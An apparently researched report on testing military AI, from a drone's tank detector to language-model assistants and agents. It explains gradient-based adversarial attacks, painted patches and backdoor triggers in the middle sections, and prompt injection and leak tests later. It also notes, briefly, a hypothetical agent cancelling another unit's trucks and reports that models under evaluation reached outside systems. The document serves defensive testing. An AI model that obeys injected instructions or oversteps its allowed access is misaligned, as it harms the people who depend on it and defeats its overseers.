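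The same researchers also held the amount of training data fixed and varied the viewing angles. Accuracy depended on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle, not on the number of training angles. If the same is true of the drone's camera, the largest gap between training angles is more informative than a contractor's claim to have trained on dozens of angles.

These percentages come from radar images of civilian vehicles, so it would be a mistake to apply them to the drone. The method is easier to apply. Testers who have the drone's model can paint the tanks out of their test pictures and check whether the model still draws boxes where the tanks stood.

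The manual suggests judging whether a test set is adequate by how much it differs from the training data and how closely it matches the operating environment. The second measure is harder to apply before fielding because it depends on the programme's guess about where the drone will go.

### Leaks, synthetic pictures and averages

Test data leaks when the developers train on it or on very similar data. This often happens by accident. A contractor might film a column for ten minutes, shuffle the frames and set aside one in ten for testing. Most test frames then have a nearly identical frame in the training set, taken a thirtieth of a second earlier or later. The manual rules out any "common instance" between the independent set and the others, but two neighbouring frames are arguably different instances. It is safer to keep all footage from each flight, or better still from each location,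 in one set.

To check whether test pictures leaked into the training data, testers can photograph the same range again from the air in the same conditions and measure the model's accuracy on the new pictures. A sharp drop suggests that the model was trained on the old ones. Labelling mistakes can also reveal a leak. If a tank in the test set is wrongly labelled as a truck, and the model also labels it a truck, the model may well have learned that label from the same picture.

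The manual allows synthetic pictures in the independent set, and they are useful for conditions that are too rare or dangerous to stage. But if the same software made both the training and the test pictures, the model may have learned to rely on features the software produces, such as clean edges and evenly spread dust, which would inflate its test score.

Scoring real and synthetic pictures separately can reveal that a model does worse on the real ones. Suppose the model finds 2,910 of 3,000 synthetic vehicles (97%) and 39 of 50 real ones (78%). The combined score is 96.7%, which hides the poor result on real pictures. Fifty vehicles is a small sample, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval, which runs from about 65% to 87%, is well below the synthetic score. The manual requires test plans to state which data are real and which are synthetic. Testers should also photograph some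 of the simulated conditions in the real world, because otherwise the gap could come from the real scenes being harder.

An average can hide a weak condition even when every picture is real. The 380 vehicles out of 400 might break down like this:

| Time of flight | Vehicles | Found | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midday | 360 | 352 | 97.8% | 95.7% to 98.9% |
| Just after dawn | 40 | 28 | 70% | 55% to 82% |
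| All flights | 400 | 380 | 95% | 92.4% to 96.7% |

A unit that meets half its vehicles just after dawn and the rest at midday would see a detection rate of about 84%. The overall rate of 95% applies only to a unit that meets nine vehicles at midday for every one at dawn, which happened to be the mix in the test flights.

Testers should choose these conditions before they see the results. If they divide the vehicles into 20 groups afterwards, one group may well look bad by chance, and the contractor will be right to object. Testers need new flights to confirm any weakness they find this way.

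Testing combinations of conditions is harder still. Five conditions with three settings each, such as low, medium and high dust, make 243 combinations, and 299 passes in each would total 72,657. The manual lists combinatorial testing among the methods testers are expected to use, and a smaller version of it covers only pairs of settings. There are 90 such pairs, and each flight covers ten, so about a dozen well-chosen flights can include them all. Those flights can reveal that the model fails in low sun with heavy dust, but they are too few to measure how often. They could easily miss a failure that occurs only when the sun is low, the dust is heavy and the tanks are under nets.

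## Testing against deliberate attack

An enemy with a copy of the drone's model can use it to calculate a disguise, instead of waiting for a chance combination of sun, dust and netting to cause an error. Testers therefore have to search for the inputs that make the model perform worst, as well as sampling typical ones.

### Searching for the worst input

To a model, a picture is a list of numbers x that give the brightness of each pixel. Let y be the correct answer, and let L(x, y) be the model's loss, a number that rises as its answer gets worse. The tester looks for a change d that will

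maximise L(x + d, y), with no entry in d larger than ε in size.

The limit ε keeps the altered picture close to the original. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, few people would notice a change of 2.

The search uses the same calculus as training. In training, developers compute the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each parameter on the loss, and adjust the parameters to lower the loss on a fixed set of pictures. An attacker leaves the parameters fixed, computes the gradient for the picture's pixel values instead, and adjusts those to raise the loss.

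A simplified detector shows why deliberate changes to an image work so much better than random ones. It adds up 10,000 pixels, half with a weight of +1 and half with a weight of −1, and draws a box if the total exceeds a threshold. If a tank scores 2,000 above the threshold, a tester can make the box disappear by lowering every positively weighted pixel by one brightness level and raising all the others by one, which reduces the total by 10,000. If each pixel instead moves up or down one level at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the total typically shifts by about 100, the square root of 10,000. A fall of 2,000 would be 20 times the typical shift, so no feasible number of random trials would produce it. Many real detectors are more complicated but behave enough like a sum over very small changes for the comparison to hold.

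Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that a model gets right when the attacker makes the worst change within the limit. For the drone, the equivalent is the detection rate under attack. If the model finds 380 of 400 vehicles in unaltered pictures and the tester then finds changes that hide 310 of those 380, the rate falls from 95% to 17.5%.

The 17.5% figure is an upper limit on the true worst case, because a better search might hide a tank that this one failed to hide. The figure means little unless the report also gives ε, the search method and the effort spent.

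Random testing cannot rule out rare weaknesses that an enemy could exploit deliberately. Suppose one paint scheme in a million hides a tank from the model. A test of 2,995 random schemes, enough to support a claimed failure rate below 0.1%, has a 99.7% chance of including none that hides the tank. The claim would be correct for random paint schemes, but an enemy that finds one scheme that works can use it on every tank it owns.

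### Full knowledge first, then less

The red team first attacks the model with access to its design, parameters and training data. This is the quickest way to find weaknesses, and it shows roughly how vulnerable the system would be if the enemy recovered a drone. The team then repeats the attack with less information to learn how much protection secrecy gives. Smith and colleagues, whose assessment method helped set the drone's scope, want the assessors to be independent of both the developers and the mission team, so that nobody's career suffers for reporting a bad result.

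*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study from the RAND think tank, examined whether attacks meant to hide objects from US military AI are practical in war. To measure the value of secrecy, the researchers trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small pictures in ten classes. The network classified 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. They then attacked it with five different levels of knowledge about it. An attacker without the network's parameters had to train a substitute model, use it to calculate the changes to the pictures, and try the altered pictures on the real network.

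| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Design and parameters | 8% |
| Design and training data, but no parameters | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

The attack with full knowledge reduced the network's accuracy to slightly below the 10% expected from guessing among ten equally common classes. When the attacker had no knowledge, accuracy was only ten percentage points higher. It rose by just two more points when Zhang and colleagues also blurred that attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor.

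Zhang and colleagues sensibly recommend protecting parameters and training data, but these figures suggest that secrecy alone would not keep the drone safe. Their experiment used one simple network and one simple attack, and they advise the Pentagon to repeat it on the models it uses. They also altered every pixel directly, which an enemy in a desert cannot do to a distant camera's images.

### Taking the attack outdoors

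An attacker using paint faces different limits from one using pixel noise. The attacker can change a vehicle's colours freely but cannot change the sand around it, and the pattern has to work from many heights and angles. The attacker therefore searches for one pattern that raises the average loss over many simulated views. Researchers call a printed or painted pattern of this kind an adversarial patch.

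Zhang and colleagues attached one or more patches to a Jeep Wrangler and laid others on the ground along its route. A drone photographer filmed the Jeep, with and without patches, as it drove around a remote property with buildings, dense foliage and open high desert. The 1,080-pixel video was shot from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The researchers ran the footage through three detection models, each trained on a different set of pictures, and gave the attacker complete knowledge of all three.

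Adding the patches to the imagery digitally cut detection to nearly zero on every model. The printed patches had much less effect. At about 100 feet (30 metres), they caused the models to detect the Jeep as two objects. Higher up, they had no effect because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

The trial is good evidence that digital tests can greatly overstate how well a patch works outdoors. It is weaker evidence of how often patches work, because Zhang and colleagues describe the results by height but don't give a success rate for each height, angle and kind of light. In addition, none of the three models had a "Jeep" category, two were not built for desert scenes, and one often labelled the unpatched Jeep a building, although all three could usually locate it.

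The 100-foot limit is specific to that camera and those patches. A patch works only if it covers enough pixels in the image, and in clear air a lens with ten times the magnification would show as much detail from 1,000 feet. A better camera would help the hypothetical drone find tanks, but it might also let the enemy's paint work from farther away.

A second RAND trial tested an attack on speech transcription software over real radio equipment. The attack adds faint static to a recording so that software transcribes it wrongly while a person hears the right words. In one example, "we plan on retreating" became "continue forward". The researchers transmitted both altered and unaltered clips by radio, but the received audio was too noisy for the software to transcribe either kind properly. The trial showed that the software was unfit for that radio link, but it provided little evidence about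 the attack because the unaltered clips failed too.

The drone's testers can avoid the same difficulty by flying over three versions of each vehicle: one with ordinary camouflage, one with the calculated pattern, and one with an equally bright pattern of random shapes. If the random pattern hides the vehicle just as well, the enemy does not need a copy of the model to hide it. Five heights, three camera angles and two kinds of light make 30 combinations, or 90 passes if the drone flies over each version once per combination. That is enough passes to find a large effect but not to measure a rare one.

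### Repairing the model and attacking it again

Suppose the calculated pattern works at 150 metres. The contractor adds pictures of patterned tanks to the training set, retrains the model and flies the same tanks past the drone again. The model now finds nearly all of them, and the contractor reports that the problem is fixed.

The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the red team fitted the pattern to the old model. Almost any change to the model, even one that adds no real resistance, spoils the fit a little. In RAND's table, an attack left the original network at 8% when it was calculated on that network, and at 10% to 18% when it was calculated on a different one. A developer who swapped one network for another could have reported a gain of about that size.

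A radar experiment in the same study stopped at this stage. Zhang and colleagues simulated a corner reflector, a cheap metal shape that shows up as a bright spot on radar, at the centre of vehicles from the MSTAR radar images. The model's score for finding and naming vehicles fell from 57% to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the model was retrained on images with the centred reflector, its score recovered to 56%, and the researchers concluded that the tactic was no longer effective.

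Retraining helped against one small reflector in one position. The researchers did not look for the placement that would most harm the retrained model. They expected that a large enough reflector could hide a scene completely, but did not test one.

An adaptive attack is one that the red team designs to overcome the contractor's repair. If the contractor smooths each picture before the model receives it, the team includes the smoothing in its calculation and maximises L(r(x + d), y) instead of L(x + d, y), where r is the smoothing step. If the contractor adds an alarm for strange-looking pictures, the team looks for a pattern that hides the tank without setting off the alarm.

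Some repairs obstruct the search without making the model more robust. For instance, a step that rounds off brightness values can make the gradient zero almost everywhere, so a simple search stalls and the model appears robust. The red team can check for this by setting ε large enough to turn every picture plain grey. Accuracy under attack should then fall to the level of guessing, and if it does not, the search is faulty. The search may also be faulty if an attack calculated on a substitute model does better than one calculated with full knowledge of the real model.

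Other repairs do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues considered keeping spare models to replace one whose parameters the enemy had stolen. They divided the training data into three parts to make three models, but each model was weaker because it had less data. Under an attack by someone with no inside knowledge, these models scored 10% to 12%, while a single model trained on all the data scored 18%. They also tried shuffling the pixels in a secret way before classification, which made attacks much less effective but reduced the model's accuracy by 20%. A drone would also have to carry the secret on board, so an enemy who recovered the drone might learn how the pixels were shuffled.

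Repeated rounds of attack and repair cannot prove that the next attack will fail, so the programme needs a rule for when to stop. Testers can base this rule on the time, skill and access that the threat model assumes an enemy is likely to have. They might then report that four specialists with access to the model's parameters worked for six weeks, and that their best pattern reduced detection at 150 metres from 95% to 80%. A later reader can compare that effort with what the enemy could devote to an attack.

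### Examining a model for backdoors

Testers who search only for the worst paint are assuming that nobody tampered with the model's training. In the drone's threat model, the intelligence service has someone at the labelling firm who could corrupt the training data. The contractor may also have started from a downloaded model, which could already have been compromised.

If the testers have the training images, they can recheck a sample of the labels. Suppose the recruit has altered 50 labels out of 100,000. A random sample of 1,000 has only about a 39% chance of including at least one of them, and the testers would have to check about 5,800 to raise that chance to 95%. They would still have to recognise the error as deliberate. Checking a single worker's output, or pictures with an unusual marking, could give a better chance of finding the altered labels with less work.

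The buyer often has only the finished model. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set up its TrojAI programme for this case. "Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor. The programme began in 2020 with detection and added removal in 2022. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to look for a backdoor after training.

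Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model on any images. In the simplest version, an analyst trains a classifier to tell many models known to be clean from many with planted backdoors. The method is quick, but Reese and colleagues found that it did best on smaller models when the analysts had such reference sets. It became much less effective on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out.

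In trigger inversion, the analyst picks a wrong answer, such as "truck", and searches for the smallest pattern that produces it when added to many different pictures of tanks. In a clean model the pattern usually has to be large. If a small marking makes the model label nearly every tank a truck, someone may have planted it as a trigger. The search resembles the one for adversarial inputs, but a single pattern has to work on many pictures, and the analyst may have to repeat the search for every pair of answers. Trigger inversion takes far more computing than weight analysis. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

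The teams' results depended on the size of the model and the kind of data, so they do not give a buyer a single detection rate to apply to a new model. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took significant work. The programme scored the detectors on models it had withheld from the teams, and its test teams also studied overfitting in the detectors. An overfitted detector may recognise backdoors planted by one laboratory but miss those planted by a foreign intelligence service.

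Backdoors are presumably rare, which lowers a scanner's precision just as the rarity of vehicles lowers the drone's. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one supplied model in 200 has a backdoor, and that the scanner catches 90% of those models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Only about one flagged model in 12 would have a backdoor. A clean result is more useful, since it would lower the chance of a backdoor from one in 200 to about one in 1,900, assuming the enemy has not designed its backdoor to escape this scanner.

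Some of the flagged models will have weaknesses that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues found that models often pick up "natural trojans" from shortcuts in their training data, as when pictures of cows always include grass. An enemy can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. If a marking hides tanks from the drone, its origin hardly matters in deciding whether to field the drone, but it matters a good deal in deciding whether to keep using the labelling firm.

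Engineers who find a backdoor may still be unable to remove it. They can try to reject pictures that seem to contain the trigger, clean each picture before it reaches the model, or correct the model itself. The attempts in TrojAI reduced the threat, but Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved scientific problem. A programme with enough time would probably do better to discard the model and train a new one on trusted data. The problem is even harder for large language models, for which Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods obsolete.

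### The objection that laboratory attacks fail in war

Overall, RAND concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. The attacker needs a lot of information, cannot choose the camera's viewpoint, and often has a cheaper option that works better. Zhang and colleagues estimated that, for a surveillance aircraft at 25,000 feet looking at a target 250 kilometres away, a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field.

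Their speech experiments support the point about simpler methods. The accuracy of speaker-identification software fell from 82% to 70% when the researchers added calculated static, to 56% with ordinary static, and to 32% with a 10% cut in the sampling rate, which listeners did not notice. The comparison puts the calculated static at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers designed it to fool transcription software. Even so, a red team should try simple methods such as nets, mud and noise before spending a month on gradient-based attacks.

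Zhang and colleagues argue less convincingly that even if a patch fooled the model in 99% of video frames, the model would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. Their calculation assumes 30 independent frames a second. Neighbouring frames are not independent, so the model could miss the vehicle for much of a pass.

The claim that attackers need a lot of knowledge is also hard to reconcile with RAND's own table, in which an attacker with no knowledge cut accuracy from 73% to 18%. Distance gave much better protection than secrecy, but a ground robot drives right up to the objects it must recognise, and a small drone may fly low. The study also did not cover decoys, which an enemy would use to cause false alarms.

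*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) agrees with the earlier RAND work that many academic attacks may fail in real situations, and adds that ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical if the attacker can gain access. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter on testing for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. It still recommends that testers attack the AI component directly. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that the design of the surrounding system and its procedures can be an effective defence, and tries to identify when a more robust model is worth pursuing.

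RAND also recommends combining several sensors, since paint that fools a camera will not fool a radar. This would make the enemy's job harder, but sensors can fail together. Zhang and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Two of its three types of sensor failed to identify her correctly. Its software changed its classification of her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash, and discarded its record of her movement each time.

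The debate lacks field evidence. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, reports that most demonstrations of these attacks have taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and have access to the model's inner workings. According to DARPA's programme page *SABER*, nobody has practically demonstrated the attacks in operational settings, so the security risks of AI on the battlefield remain largely unknown. RAND's Jeep example is good reason to doubt that a patch would work at long range, but it doesn't justify skipping the trial for a drone that flies at 100 metres, and it is irrelevant to attacks that corrupt the training set.

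### From GARD to SABER

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme, announced in 2019, funded research into defences that would work against broad classes of attack. It also produced public software for testing attacks and defences under common conditions. A later DARPA programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is an attempt to build a red team that can attack complete systems in the field.

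*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), the programme manager's presentation to possible bidders, marks eight places where an attacker could interfere. They range from the scene where developers collect training data, through the sensors, databases and links, to a patch placed in view of the finished system. The SABER team is to combine physical deception, adversarial attacks on the model, cyber attacks and electronic warfare. An attack counts only if it affects the AI, so breaking into a network qualifies if it leads to a corrupted picture, for example, but not if it merely shuts the network down.

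DARPA's SABER program plans two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow or stop a self-driving ground vehicle crossing rough terrain. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise has experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) says the team will work at four levels of access, from "white-box" to "hidden-box", and will test poisoned data pipelines. The program excludes systems built on language models.

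Bastian proposes to score the red team with

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C),

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to one. The goal for the last experiment in each exercise is an R 40% above the starting value.

A team could reach that goal without doing any more damage. With equal weights, a first experiment with P = 0.8, T = 0.6 and C = 0.7 gives an R of about 1.43. If the team then makes the same attack faster and cheaper, so that T and C both fall to 0.35, R rises 40% to 2.0, although the vehicle performs the same as before. The measure is reasonable because cheap attacks are a real danger, but an official deciding whether to field the vehicle would need P on its own. The presentation also calls 1/R a proxy for security risk, although 1/R falls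 as attacks improve, so a lower figure would mean greater danger.

SABER will not repair the systems it tests and attack them again either. DARPA says it is interested in assessing vulnerabilities and not in defence, although the red team will share its findings with the systems' owners. Someone else would have to pay for the repairs and for a new attack to test them.

The programme started later than its first timetable implied. DARPA wanted full proposals by May 2025, but SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of the official notice, dates a $3,888,370 contract with BAE Systems to 1 February 2026. BidPulsar, a site that tracks federal contracts, lists a second award that month, of $4,699,075 to Lockheed Martin. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data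 poisoning* (2026) says more awards may follow.

SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, based on an interview with Bastian, describes four months of preparation before the ground-vehicle exercise. If preparation began with the February awards, that exercise would have begun around June 2026 and would end in early 2027, and the drone exercise would run until about the end of 2027. As of October 2026, DARPA does not appear to have published any results.

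The vehicles in SABER's ground exercise may be deployed before the programme finishes testing them. One bidder's question to DARPA assumed that the exercise would use vehicles from RACER, another DARPA programme. Testers at Fort Knox consider packs of those vehicles ready for deployment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. SABER's participants need Secret clearances for the exercises, and DARPA must approve anything they publish. The Pentagon's operational test office is one of the programme's partners, so it may learn how the vehicles performed long before outside researchers do.

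## Testing language models and AI agents

The Department of Defense manual that sets the rules for the drone's operational test does not cover language models. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the drone's does. It excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The Pentagon plans to extend the manual when test procedures for them mature.

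Despite the exclusion, a programme must still be tested, since the general policy and statutes on operational testing presumably still apply. But they give a tester little help in deciding how often to repeat a question, or what counts as an error in a two-page summary. The line between what the manual covers and what it excludes is also awkward to draw. If the drone's detector passed its findings to a language model that wrote the patrol report, the manual would cover the detector but not the report.

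Meanwhile, military use of the models has spread. On 31 August 2026, officials announced that Grok and ChatGPT were joining Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Beyond office work, US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of a 38-day campaign, according to the War on the Rocks commentary on the Barrier Removal Board.

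Work since the manual came out has mostly consisted of separate projects. DefenseScoop's *Army moves to assess AI’s ‘unpredictable behaviors’ and safeguard autonomous systems* (2026) describes an Army deal for a prototype called GUARD, which is supposed to detect unpredictable AI behaviour. Someone would still have to decide how much unpredictable behaviour is too much. The Pentagon has also worked with Scale AI on ways to test models. The Federation of American Scientists' policy proposal *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the Pentagon to replace vendor-led and ad hoc evaluations with tests it leads itself.

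### How to test a staff assistant

A hypothetical assistant for a brigade's logistics staff searches several thousand reports, answers questions about them and drafts a daily summary. It cannot send messages or change records, and officers must check each figure against the cited report before they pass it on.

Testers begin with questions whose answers they already know. Logistics officers might write 300 such questions from the reports in the store and withhold them from the vendor, for the same reason that testers withhold the drone's independent test set. Asking how many trucks the second battalion had fit to drive on 3 June tests whether the assistant can find a number. Harder questions require it to add up the returns of three battalions, or choose between a report and a later correction. A high score on a public benchmark is weak evidence that the assistant will choose the correction.

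Figures are easy to mark. To mark a summary, testers can list the facts it should contain, then count how many are missing and how many of the summary's statements the reports don't support. Testers should count omissions separately because readers seldom notice them. An officer can look up a number that seems suspicious, but if the summary leaves out a fuel shortage, the officer has no reason to check for one.

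Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) notes that answers can vary substantially even under settings that users expect to remove the randomness. Testers therefore ask each question several times.

Suppose two assistants both score 90% when testers ask each of the 300 questions ten times. The consistent assistant answers 270 questions correctly every time and the other 30 incorrectly every time. The erratic assistant has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly on each run. If the testers had asked each question only once, they could not have told the two apart.

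If testers find that most of the consistent assistant's 30 failures involve corrected reports, they can warn officers about such reports. Asking this assistant again will not help, because it will give the same wrong answer. The erratic assistant's errors have no pattern to warn about, but an officer who asks three times and takes the majority answer will be right about 97% of the time. Repeated questions can also add less evidence than their number suggests. With the correction for grouped trials used for the drone's flights, the consistent assistant's 3,000 answers count as only 300 trials.

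Some test questions should have no answer. Testers might ask for the fuel state of a bridging company that does not exist, and count how often the assistant makes one up. According to War on the Rocks, leading models invented answers about non-existent things up to 94% of the time on a benchmark called HalluLens, and gave made-up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. These figures are a poor guide to how the logistics assistant will perform, because HalluLens dates from 2025, so newer models may do better, and because it has models answer from memory, whereas the assistant can search for the report. But the wide range suggests that a programme cannot rely on a fabrication rate measured on another model or task.

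An assistant could avoid fabrication by refusing every question. Testers therefore need to report how often it refuses questions that have answers, much as they report the drone's false alarms alongside its detection rate.

The store also holds reports that some users are not allowed to read. To test for leaks, testers can plant a false but distinctive figure in a restricted report, such as a stock of 7,313 fuel cans, then log in as a user without access and try to extract it. They might ask for the figure itself, a rounded version, or a translation of the report. An assistant that refuses all three requests may still give the brigade's total stock, and the user can then work out the restricted figure by subtracting the other depots' stocks.

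The value of such a test depends heavily on the system's design. If the search function returns only reports that the user may read, the model never receives the restricted figure and cannot reveal it. Testers can check that function like any other access control. If the search returns everything and the model has instructions to withhold restricted information, the only protection is that the model follows them, and a hundred failed attempts by testers do not show that a cleverer user would fail. A search filter doesn't help if the vendor trained the model on the restricted reports, because the model may then have memorised the figure.

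Attackers can carry out prompt injection by placing instructions in documents that a language model reads. The model receives its instructions and these documents as one stream of text, and Richard and colleagues point out that retrieved content can act as both data and instruction. Checking a document's format therefore doesn't show that it is safe to read. Testers can prepare two copies of a captured report, one with a hidden instruction to leave out a fuel convoy, and compare the model's summaries. Without the clean copy, they could not tell whether the attack had worked or the model had left out the convoy for some other reason.

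They also need harmless documents that contain many instructions. A military order consists largely of commands, so a filter that discards anything phrased as a command would stop the attack but also leave most of the order out of the summary.

An attack that rarely succeeds is still dangerous if the enemy can try it often. Suppose a hidden line works 2% of the time and the enemy plants it in 100 documents. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%. When the vendor adds a filter, the red team has to rewrite its lines to get past it, just as it redesigns its paint after the contractor retrains the drone's model. The easiest protection may be to limit what the assistant can do. A hidden line could still make this assistant leave out a convoy, which is serious, but it couldn't make the assistant e-mail the reports to anyone, because the assistant has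 no way to send e-mail.

### The red-team pilot on medical models

The Pentagon tried crowdsourcing this work for chatbots in military medicine, and its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced the results in January 2025. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, ran the exercise with the Defense Health Agency, which manages military hospitals. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts compared three popular language models in two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice, and reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases.

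Recruiting clinicians made sense because they can recognise a dangerous dose or a missing allergy that a computer-security specialist might overlook. The 800 reports come to about four per participant, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of prompts they tried and the number of reports that described the same fault. A crowd of testers is much better at finding different kinds of failure than at measuring how often each one occurs.

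The office planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors and tools. The datasets would measure performance as long as the vendors had not already seen them.

### The evaluation system sought in March 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered that new models be deployed within 30 days of their release, which leaves little time to build a new test for each one. On 11 March the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a common testing system. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) describes the two parts of the project, called MYSTIC DEPOT. One is a method for writing benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with scoring rules. The other is a harness, the software that connects to a model,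 runs the tasks and records the scores.

The benchmarks must work for unclassified, secret and top secret tasks and resist gaming, such as a vendor tuning its model to the test. Vendors must also set baselines using open models, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*. Without a baseline, a buyer can't tell whether a model that scores 80% is much better than a freely available one, which might score 50% or 79%.

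The harness has to run even on networks with no outside connection. The government wants it to simulate poor communications, launch automated attacks with hostile prompts, and compare how people, AI, and people working with AI perform the same work. Michael Peck writes in Military Times that it should also allow safe audits of AI agents and report results in a form decision-makers can act on.

These requirements match much of what the Federation of American Scientists proposed, including tests of mission-specific abilities and of human-AI teams. But the solicitation also favours broad applicability over "single-program optimization", which is at odds with mission-specific testing. A shared set of logistics questions would not contain the invented brigade's abbreviations or reflect its habit of correcting reports a day late, so the brigade would probably still have to write some of its own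 questions.

Repeated use also makes a benchmark less reliable. If a model runs on its vendor's computers, every test question passes through them. Running the harness on an isolated network could therefore protect the questions as much as it protects military secrets.

Companies had 13 days to respond. Under the Defense Innovation Unit's general rules, a notice of this kind "may result" in a prototype award. Companies submit a brief and make a pitch, and the Unit may then invite a full proposal if it has the funding. The notice is good evidence of what government testers felt they lacked in March 2026, but it does not show that they have since received it.

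### Why agents are harder to test

An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and memory. Suppose the vendor turns the logistics assistant into an agent. An officer tells it to plan tomorrow's fuel deliveries, and it queries the battalions' databases, checks the routes, drafts a schedule and books the trucks.

If a task takes 50 independent steps and an agent completes each step 99% of the time, it will complete the whole task about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To complete 95% of such tasks, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.9% on each step.

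The steps in a real task are seldom independent. If the agent repaired half of its errors before they did any harm, its effective error rate would be 0.5% a step and it would complete about 78% of tasks. But one early mistake that goes unnoticed, such as a wrong date, can spoil every later step. Testers therefore cannot calculate the success rate for whole tasks from tests of single steps, and have to run whole tasks instead. Each run takes much longer than a single question, so they get fewer trials for the same money.

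An agent can also reach a good result in a bad way. For example, it might produce a sound schedule by cancelling another unit's trucks to make room. Richard and colleagues call the agent's sequence of steps a trajectory and want testers to judge it as well as the outcome.

The Pentagon is already developing agents for commanders through Agent Network, which it launched in June 2026. The agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options. In its announcement, the Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues examined whether existing test methods could fulfill such a promise.

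### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Richard and colleagues, most of whom belong to an AI governance taskforce at Arcadia Impact, screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO sources. They extracted 240 testing practices, including methods, metrics, protocols and templates. They then looked for the assumptions each method makes about the system under test, and kept the eight that the descriptions stated or directly implied. They also interviewed a dozen experts in testing, procurement and policy.

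| Assumption | What testers rely on | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | One case can stand for a class of similar cases | It puts together new combinations of actions during the task |
| Specifiable inputs | They decide in advance what the system will receive | It chooses which sources to query |
| Fixed connections | The tools and databases stay the same as in the test | It can gain tools, or other agents to work with, after approval |
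| Repeatable behaviour | Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process | Each step affects the next, so small differences can grow |
| Current evidence | Results hold until someone changes the system | Its memory alters its behaviour with no change of software |
| Stable objective | The goal stays fixed during the test | It reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents exchange free text that nobody specified in advance |
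| Supervisability | An operator can follow the system and step in | It acts fast, and its behaviour shifts over time |

Testers often sort inputs into classes and try one example from each, which works if the members of a class behave alike. In one of the review's scenarios, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas and, an hour before the main attack begins, reassigning the unit that screens it. Both proposals belong to the class "reassign a unit", so a tester who sampled only the maintenance move would learn nothing about the dangerous one. The tester could create a separate class for screening units, but would first have to recognize the need for one.

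An agent that can use tools has some influence over its own test. Suppose testers degrade one ship's radar to see how well an agent tracks nearby vessels. The agent may respond by querying other ships. The testers have then changed both the conditions and the information the agent works from, and either could cause a worse result. Testers must also secure the test site itself, because Richard and colleagues cite July 2026 statements in which OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under evaluation had reached real outside systems.

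Memory changes the agent between tests. In the naval scenario, the agent passes its picture of the sea and its earlier inferences to each new watch, without marking the inferences as such. After three weeks, it may behave differently from the agent that testers approved, even though the software has the same version number. Freezing the memory would preserve the tested agent but remove the continuity between watches that the navy wanted.

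A changing objective is harder to detect. An agent may rightly reorder its priorities because of new intelligence, but it could produce the same list by misreading the commander's intent.

Delegation can cause failures even when every part works. In another scenario, a planning agent assigns supply, strike and reconnaissance plans to three subagents. Each returns a sound plan, but the plans assume different troop positions and timings, and the conflict appears only when the planning agent combines them. Testing each subagent separately would not reveal the conflict.

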